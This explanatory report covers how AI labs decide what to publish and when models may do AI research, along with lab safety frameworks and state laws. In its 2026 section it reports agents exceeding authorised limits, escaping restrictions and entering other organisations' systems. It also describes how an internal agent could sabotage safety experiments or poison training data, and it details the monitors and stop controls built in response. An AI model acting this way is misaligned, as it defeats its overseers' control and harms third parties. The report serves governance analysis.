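The Partnership also described how a lab could delay a paper until a fixed date, until a safeguard is in place, or until an outside event, such as another group coming close to the same result. It warned that a company might cite responsibility to justify an overly restrictive policy when its real aim was to protect its intellectual property. The recommendations are not binding, and they include no way for outsiders to recognise such a company.

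OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. The quoted sentence doesn't indicate how much each reason counted, but Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was a less pressing reason than competition for the time being. OpenAI also planned to share more details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

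Within five years, OpenAI went from predicting that safety concerns would reduce its publishing to citing competition as well. Both explanations may have been accurate when OpenAI gave them. By 2023 the company had a popular product, growing revenue and a $10 billion investment from Microsoft, so it had more reasons to keep its research secret.

### Who signs off now

The frontier labs reveal little about how they approve papers. The public information comes from a few company statements and from staff who talked to journalists.

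Google DeepMind has had the most visible review process. Wasil and colleagues, drawing on a 2022 account by DeepMind staff, describe an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. Demis Hassabis, who led the lab, suggested in an interview with TIME that the industry's culture of open publication might need to end because of the technology's danger.

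In a 2023 statement that Wasil and colleagues cite, Anthropic said it rarely published capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. The company didn't say who decides in a particular case. Sam McCandlish's defence of the cuts to METR's study suggests that Anthropic still reasons this way, though he also cited commercial sensitivity. Anthropic's publication record can't show which motive is stronger, because a lab that cared only about profit and its reputation would also publish safety research and keep its training methods to itself.

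OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has a safety and security committee that could halt a product release, according to Claims Journal (2026). Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) calls this "an effective approval right" over the company's actions, including model releases, but adds the word "supposedly". Neither source mentions any power over research papers. If the committee has none, OpenAI's management could publish a training method the committee thinks is dangerous, or keep secret a finding the committee thinks the public needs.

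### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the story, whose sources were seven current and former research scientists. "Strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months. Researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing, according to two people who knew the process. The published accounts don't describe written criteria or a way to appeal.

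Three former researchers told the newspaper that the papers that met the most resistance were those with ideas competitors could exploit and those that made Google's Gemini model look bad beside its rivals. The first group might include faster training methods, and an embargo on those could in principle serve safety as well as profit. It is hard to see a safety reason for holding back the second group, since users and outside safety researchers often need papers about a model's weaknesses.

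Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider research community. In that reply, the company did not deny the embargo or give a safety reason for it. DeepMind is the only frontier lab whose staff have described the reasons for a specific publication rule, and they described commercial ones.

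Nolan also reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, observed that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research.

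The rules may have contributed, but two data points three years apart can't establish whether the decline began before or after DeepMind changed its policy. Competitors were also growing quickly and offering shares that could soon become very valuable. Current and former staff who spoke to Nolan blamed those offers, low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and some disliked the shift from open-ended science to products.

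The departing researchers' choice of employer is also evidence against the theory. Of those who left in the twelve months before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, more than to any other company. Anthropic is known for rarely publishing its capabilities research, so someone whose main complaint was that DeepMind wouldn't let them publish would be unlikely to go there. Zeki did find a net loss of specialists in language and multimodal models, who made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. The embargo probably affected these specialists most, but they are also the people other labs most wanted to hire. A better test would compare DeepMind teams whose papers fell under the embargo with similar teams whose papers didn't, before and after the rule began.

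### A more formal review

Wasil and colleagues propose that each lab set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would skim each paper's abstract, clear most papers without a full review, and write a recommendation to management on the rest. It could advise the lab to publish, to withhold, or to publish without certain training details. At 2022 publication rates, they expected only three to ten full reviews a year. Researchers would also answer a questionnaire about, among other things, how publication would affect the race between labs.

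Each lab would decide whether the board's view was binding, and if it wasn't, management could ignore it. Wasil and colleagues also recognise that a board member who knows that executives want to publish may fear retaliation for objecting. With a training method, the opposite pressure seems at least as likely, because executives would usually prefer to keep the method secret and a board member might have to argue for publishing it.

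Their third proposal would protect a team's credit for findings it holds back. The team would write its paper, timestamp it and keep it in an encrypted private repository until another team published the same finding. The first team would then release its paper with a short statement of its security reasons for waiting. Robert Hooke did something similar when he published his law of springs as an anagram, so that he could keep it secret and still prove later that he had found it first. A team could appeal for an exemption if the benefits of publishing, for example to safety research, outweighed the risks.

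This would remove one reason to rush to publish. But if two labs both store the same method privately, both papers stay hidden unless the labs also set a time limit. Wasil and colleagues leave that limit up to the lab. They also encourage researchers to consult the board early, particularly before large training runs, and that advice could influence whether a lab pursues a method at all.

### Labs that publish their methods

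Several Chinese developers publish much more. In its January 2025 report on its R1 model, DeepSeek explained how it used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to make the model reason at length. It also released the weights for anyone to use commercially, but did not release the training data. In the United States, the Allen Institute for AI, which held back its large model in 2019, now publishes the weights, data and training code of its OLMo models.

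Labs also have commercial reasons to publish. Partnership on AI notes that a company can gain market power by giving away tools that others then build on, and a newcomer may need a reputation more than secrecy. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, argued in a 2024 interview that the company lost little by publishing, because a closed model gives only a temporary advantage, and that publishing helped attract talented staff. Mint claims that open-source labs, particularly in China, tend to care less about safety, but gives no evidence. A lab may publish because it thinks acceleration is good, because it thinks its own paper makes no difference, or because it profits, and readers can't tell which from the paper itself.

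### Publishing systems that improve themselves

One might expect more caution about AI systems that do AI research. The best-known published examples show little sign of it.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each result automatically and builds on the best. It found a faster way to run part of Gemini's training, which cut the training time by about 1%. Google had used another of its results, a rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres, for more than a year before the announcement. This delay is consistent with DeepMind's embargo but doesn't show that the embargo applied.

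The Darwin Gödel Machine, from researchers at Sakana AI, the University of British Columbia and elsewhere, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and tests new ones on programming tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes later systems in the same line that choose which version to build on by how well its descendants perform, or that let the agent rewrite the routine that proposes changes.

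Srikanth and colleagues work at the company Weco AI. Their own system, AIDE², is closer to automated AI research. One agent rewrites the code of a second agent, which attempts a set of AI research tasks on a fixed budget. The system keeps the rewrite only if it raises the second agent's score on data withheld from that agent. In eight days without human help, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. On four benchmarks not used in the selection, the final agent matched or beat one that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

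| System | What its developers published | What they kept back | How they treated acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | A paper on the method, and many of its results | The system's code; they offered early access to selected academics | They presented faster Gemini training as an achievement |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | A paper and the code | No major part | They called faster AI development a benefit if done safely |
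| AIDE² (2026) | The algorithm, the models used and the winning agent's design, down to numerical settings | The main text mentions nothing withheld | They made more efficient AI research the goal; the main text doesn't discuss its risks |

None of the three teams is known to have withheld anything for fear of speeding up AI development. Google's decision to keep AlphaEvolve's code private is consistent with an ordinary commercial motive, and Weco may have published partly to advertise its product. For safety, the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers ran their experiments in isolated environments under human supervision. Those precautions protect against what the agent might do during the experiments but don't affect what other labs do with the paper.

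AIDE² has not been shown to start a runaway process, which would require an improved agent to also be better at improving other agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this and called the comparison inconclusive. After three runs each, the improved agent averaged 0.780 and the human-designed agent averaged 0.782. Even so, a small team with paid access to a model could use the improvements, because they are in the agent's scaffold.

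These examples can't show how often labs withhold such work, because they can't include systems that labs keep entirely secret. The redacted METR study at Anthropic is a rare case in which outsiders know that some information about AI-driven research is missing.

### What conferences ask

Conference review is the only stage at which people outside a lab routinely judge its papers before publication. Conferences have asked about harm since 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the broader social impact of their work. NeurIPS later moved to a checklist that includes a question on societal effects.

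Shevlane studied the early version and found several weaknesses. Authors have an incentive to avoid controversial topics in their statements, and basic research is a long way from the applications that cause harm. Rejection is also a weak threat. Conferences generally let authors post their papers on public preprint sites during review, so rejecting a dangerous paper would deny its authors some prestige but wouldn't keep it from being read. And conferences can't review results that companies never submit.

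No major AI conference is known to ask authors whether their work would speed up AI development. In its checklist guidance, NeurIPS tells authors to point out any direct path to a harmful use, such as using a better image generator to make fakes for disinformation. But authors who present a generic method for training neural networks needn't mention that it could help people train such a generator faster. A method that makes all training cheaper is generic in this sense, so its authors can complete the checklist honestly without discussing whether it would speed up AI development.

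## Who decides whether a model may do AI research inside a lab?

A lab can use a model for AI research without publishing a paper or selling access to the model. The labs' safety frameworks, which are written policies that match model capabilities to safeguards, come closest to governing that choice. Twelve companies published one after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The companies can set the capability thresholds, judge whether a model has reached them, and rewrite the policies, although lawmakers have begun to tie reporting requirements to these frameworks.

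### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI would consider that threshold met if it had an agent that was a superhuman research scientist, or if a new generation of model took a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and this pace continued for several months. Its example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

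The speed test would give a late warning. If "several months" means three, the lab would have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace, and about three model generations, before the test was met. The agent test is supposed to give an earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, points out that models already beat people at some narrow research tasks, so the company needs to explain what more a model would have to do to count as superhuman.

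If a model reaches the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI tightens security, mainly to prevent theft and leaks. If the model can also carry out long tasks without direction, OpenAI wants a report on the safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI also writes. It had not specified those safeguards when it published the framework, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that month.

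OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without waiting for the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's framework covers agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance on what existed before.

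No outside body helps decide whether a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold. According to the May 2026 essay, the GPT-5.5 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) listed an external evaluator for every tracked risk except self-improvement. Government institutes and private firms had examined the biological and cyber risks.

These thresholds may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems the company is building (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

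### Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets one threshold for automated research. Anthropic's models reach it if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation.

"Dramatically" means double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, one year brings two years' worth of gains, or 81 times (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity is a much weaker condition, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

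Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, systematically test its models' behaviour, and fund ambitious security research. It also lists what every frontier lab should do at this threshold. A lab should make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals and that nobody, including insiders up to the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following that list by itself.

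Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of its responsible scaling policy, make the final decision on risk assessments and on any development or deployment that follows. After approving an assessment, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who help choose the company's directors. If they decide to go ahead largely because competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the decision.

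Anthropic's obligations for internal deployment are mostly to report on it. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater research-automation or misalignment risks than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must also cover any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research in its regular risk reports. Outsiders therefore learn of a decision that Anthropic has already made and may already be acting on.

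### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has warned that misuse of models that speed up AI progress could lead to "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models" (quoted in Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*). The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets two thresholds for such models. A model reaches the acceleration threshold when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the automation threshold when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. Both thresholds call for stronger protection of the model's weights. That version also extended DeepMind's safety case reviews, previously held before public launches, to large internal deployments of models that reach these thresholds.

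Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and had no threshold for AI research. xAI's framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control, and had no AI research threshold either. Its main measure for loss of control was how often a model lies under pressure, so a model that did most of xAI's research could have passed that test if it was honest enough.

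| Lab | Increase in pace that counts | Who makes the final decision | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Chief executive or a delegate | The board |
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier pace, probably because of automation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust, if the case rests on competitors' risks |
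| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Internal governance bodies | No outside body |

The numbers matter because a lab that has doubled its pace could be at Anthropic's threshold and nowhere near OpenAI's Critical one.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were ready, regardless of what competitors were doing.

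Anthropic (2026) replaced this on 24 February with version 3.0, and the commitment to delay now depends on competitors. It applies in two situations, both of which involve a model that has crossed the automated research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
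- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's reason is that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

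The argument is strongest when a less careful rival is close behind. But the newsletter Transformer covered the change under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses", and the policy's conditions give some support to that description. Labs keep their best models secret, so clear evidence about a competitor's next model will be rare, and Anthropic admits that it will often be unable to tell whether either situation applies. Suppose three labs adopt this policy and each would gladly pause if the others did. None can see what the others are developing, so none is obliged to pause. Competitors could at least have relied on an unconditional promise.

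The headline overstated one point, because Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some work later that year, though neither was bound by a promise to do so. Anthropic did give up an obligation that employees or the public could point to if it decided not to stop.

### How Anthropic decided it had not crossed the line

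Anthropic's determination for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, depended heavily on the wording of the threshold. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported that it found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Seven months earlier, it had answered a different question about an earlier model.

In February the relevant threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It didn't rely on them alone, and also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, the kind of analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

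Anthropic released version 3.0 two weeks later, with a new test for automated research based on the pace of progress instead of entry-level work. It has since revised that test twice. In April, it clarified that the test meant twice the progress, not twice the productivity. In July, it decided that the test would not count cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant or slows.

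If new ideas became harder to find, a lab's progress without AI might fall to half its old speed. AI tools that doubled it would only restore the old speed, so the threshold wouldn't be met, even though half of the lab's progress would then depend on its models. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady trend is a reason to expect more of the same. The threshold makes sense as a test for runaway growth, but it is a poor test of whether people still understand and control the research.

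Clymer and colleagues, whose paper came out of a workshop of 20 experts from several countries, use a test of whether a lab would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its researchers and software engineers. The test does not measure pace, so a lab could reach this point while its overall pace hardly changed. They argue that by then staff must still thoroughly understand how the lab trains its models and checks them for safety, and must be able to notice if an agent uses computing power for something nobody approved.

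To make the Opus 5.5 determination under its July wording, Anthropic had to compare the current pace with the pace it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest pace it had seen over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. It also had to judge whether automation plausibly explained a large part of any doubling, and whether the trend, if it continued, would probably bring even greater acceleration.

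The best outside evidence came later, from METR's study of Anthropic in October. METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, which is almost exactly at the threshold, but the true rate could be well above or below it. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, which would satisfy the condition about automation.

METR's result neither confirms nor refutes the system card. METR's baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the baseline under Anthropic's policy is the fastest extended period before AI contributed much. If that period had been 20% faster than METR's baseline, METR's main measurement of 1.9 times would drop to about 1.6. METR also saw unreleased models, including some that finished training after Opus 5.5 came out, so the pace could have looked slower in September. Deciding whether the pace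 is "sustained" also requires a judgement about the future as well as the past. Someone could reach either answer in good faith from the same data.

The executives who decide whether a model has crossed the threshold are also deciding whether some of Anthropic's obligations apply. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses the threshold is "highly capable". Both commitments to delay apply only to highly capable models, as does the requirement for outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. Anthropic gave METR access without being required to, though, and the Trust can ask for a review at any time.

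### What the labs did in 2026

The labs' most important decisions about internal models in 2026 followed a series of incidents in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got past restrictions during training or testing, and in some cases got into other organisations' systems. The decisions didn't come from an AI research threshold.

OpenAI made one such decision about a model that could work for a long time without supervision. After the model took actions its users hadn't wanted, the company restricted internal access and built a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of single actions. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested this by replaying a small set of the earlier sessions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.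 It then allowed the model back into use. This was a sensible sequence, but OpenAI chose the test and graded the failures even though it wanted the model back, and users have a similar conflict of interest because they decide whether an alarm is false while waiting for their work to be finished.

OpenAI's next restrictions were much larger. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these restrictions to a July incident at the company Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

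Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new rule that requires the safety, security and research teams to pause an activity when a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams therefore can't keep a run going by failing to reach a conclusion. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had not covered the model in the July incident because OpenAI underestimated what that model could do.

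In September, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, without relying on each research team to build its own off switch.

Anthropic disclosed in a post at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted cyber evaluations by outside parties. It later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

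These pauses show that labs will accept some delay even when it hurts them. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it couldn't know whether other labs were applying comparable standards. But the pauses were short, each company decided for itself when to resume, and the reasons they gave were mostly about security. Neither company is known to have stopped a model from doing AI research because the research was going too fast.

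OpenAI's experience with cyber capabilities suggests how a Critical finding on self-improvement might go. In July outside experts argued over whether the Hugging Face incident already met the cyber threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that if it didn't, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. In August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. The rule to halt until safeguards exist led to a few weeks of restrictions and then to a release. This may have been the right decision, but OpenAI itself decided whether the safeguards were sufficient.

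OpenAI was stricter with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved the public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this as an example of holding back a model to meet the company's safety standards. The base model stayed in use. Shelving a product can therefore protect customers without determining what the lab may do with the underlying model.

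### Safety cases for training runs

Until recently, most safety reviews at labs took place shortly before release. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a specified activity is acceptably safe. For a training run, OpenAI would have to show that it can contain the model, notice misbehaviour and stop it in time.

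The model doesn't exist yet, so evidence has to come from earlier or smaller models, which is roughly what OpenAI was collecting when it held its largest run in August. Such evidence is useful if behaviour changes gradually with scale, but misleading if a new ability appears halfway through the run. Pachocki's admission about the July model is a warning, because the monitoring was missing for that kind of reason. A safety case could allow for unexpected abilities by specifying which results during training would stop the run.

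Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose something similar for the whole industry. Companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed a set level of capability, and the first such level would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. InfoCom notes that they leave open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would have. Within OpenAI, the new reviews "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the board committee, so the final authority appears unchanged.

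A safety case of this kind also doesn't cover acceleration unless somebody asks for that to be included. A research model could stay in its sandbox, follow every instruction and still help the lab build a successor in half the usual time. To cover acceleration, the case would need to include an argument that the lab's safety work, and the people outside the lab who have to prepare, can keep up with both this model and the next.

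### Does keeping a model inside the lab reduce the risk?

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to doubt that their companies could release their newest models safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult to control in internal tests. People at both companies, and other researchers, were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

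An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered the proposal more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even when that hurts the company. The sources are anonymous and the article doesn't say how many employees share their view, but the disagreement doesn't depend on how many do. Anthropic's answer is largely right when a model kept internal goes on doing AI research.

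Withholding a model from the public reduces some risks. Criminals can't use it through an ordinary account, and competitors can't train their own models on its answers. If the main worry is that members of the public will use it for cyberattacks, keeping it inside the lab helps prevent that as long as nobody steals it.

A misaligned model could do the most lasting damage by sabotaging work inside the lab. Unlike a customer's chatbot, which has no access to the next model's training data, an internal research agent may need that access to do its job. Clymer and colleagues describe how an agent that works on its own successors might falsify the results of safety experiments, put bugs in code or slip harmful material into training data. They present these as risks to prepare for, not as past events. In its policy, Anthropic also expects the near-term danger of sabotage to be greatest for systems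 that AI companies use extensively themselves.

Internal models have also had weaker protection than public ones. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September that models inside labs often "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He thought missing safeguards may have contributed to some of the year's incidents, but didn't name one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off in tests that went wrong. The gap may have narrowed since then, because OpenAI now says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Labs choose how strong their internal safeguards are, so a lab that kept its best model private could protect it better than a public one.

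Better safeguards would not stop a model from speeding up AI research. If a model doubles the pace of research and the lab keeps it private for six months, the lab makes a year's progress at the old rate while everyone else judges the state of AI by the previous model. The lab could also run experiments on computing power that would otherwise have served customers. Keeping models internal permanently could eventually slow a lab down, because lost sales might leave less money for chips. But in the first months, when the lab could be training a successor, keeping the model internal seems more likely to speed research up.

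Withholding a model reduces this risk only if the lab also restricts what the model does internally. The lab could bar the model from AI research or cap the computing power its experiments may use. One proposal would let a model do AI research only if the public can already use it. Without such a restriction, withholding a model can also mean that outsiders learn less about it. OpenAI promises to publish its test results for "major deployments" but doesn't specify whether internal ones count. Anthropic would have to give the public an analysis within 30 days, but only after determining that the model's risks were significantly greater than those it had already described.

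## What do laws and governments require now?

A lab that doesn't release its best model still has some legal duties. California already requires the largest developers to report to the state on risks from internal use, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union's rules mostly apply once a model reaches the market, and early federal review in the United States is voluntary.

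### What California asks about internal use

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a lab to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a model. The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model kept inside the lab does not require this report.

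Two other duties do cover a lab's internal use of its models. The framework must describe how the lab reviews risks before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", though the law doesn't define "extensively". If the lab assesses the catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, it must send a summary of the assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the lab chooses and gives the office in writing.

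The definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must result from a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The definition doesn't include faster AI research, so a lab could report that it had examined the chance of an internal model escaping and found it low, without mentioning that the model had doubled the pace of research.

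The public doesn't see these summaries. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis of *SB 53* (2025), late amendments removed the assessments of internal use from public disclosure. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, and the office may show them only to staff with a specific need to know. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish one on the internal-use summaries.

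Labs must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of reportable incident involve actual casualties or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody would probably count only if it also deceived its developer in this way.

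Employees can also alert the authorities. A lab must not punish staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. This protection might not cover a research engineer who notices that a model is now choosing the experiments, but California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations.

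SB 53 also makes some of a lab's promises enforceable. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its published framework, for up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any lab the law covers. The lab writes the framework, though, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law in December 2025 and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a separate, voluntary policy.

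Research that makes training more efficient can take a model below the law's computing threshold without making it less capable. Suppose a model would have taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and a new method halves that. The same model now takes 0.75 × 10^26 operations and no longer meets the law's definition of a frontier model. In practice, a frontier lab would probably use the saved computing to train a stronger model and stay above the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

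### New York's filing and Illinois's auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final version replaced much of the original text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and it no longer includes the ban on deployment.

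The final law contains one rule that applies before release. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The Act lists no grounds for rejecting a filing because the research is dangerous. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

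New York's rulemaking power could be more important. The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that may consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps use that power to ask labs what share of their AI research their own models carry out. No other authority in these three states has such an explicit power to add to what labs must report. The office must also agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California the lab can choose another reasonable schedule itself.

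Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits and the duty to publish a framework begin on 1 January 2028. The disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start a year earlier, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

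The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no separate start date for internal-use summaries. A lab might therefore have to give Illinois a summary in 2027, before the state requires it to have a framework for assessing internal use.

An Illinois auditor can't have a financial interest in the lab or a fee that depends on the findings. The lab must hand over everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports on whether the lab substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the lab must publish the report with its redactions and send the state the same version.

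The audit can catch a lab that ignores its own framework, but it doesn't review the framework itself. If a framework allows a model to run research unsupervised, a lab that lets one do so can still pass. The auditor may also see details that officials don't, because the Act guarantees the state's emergency management agency and attorney general only the redacted report.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
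|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
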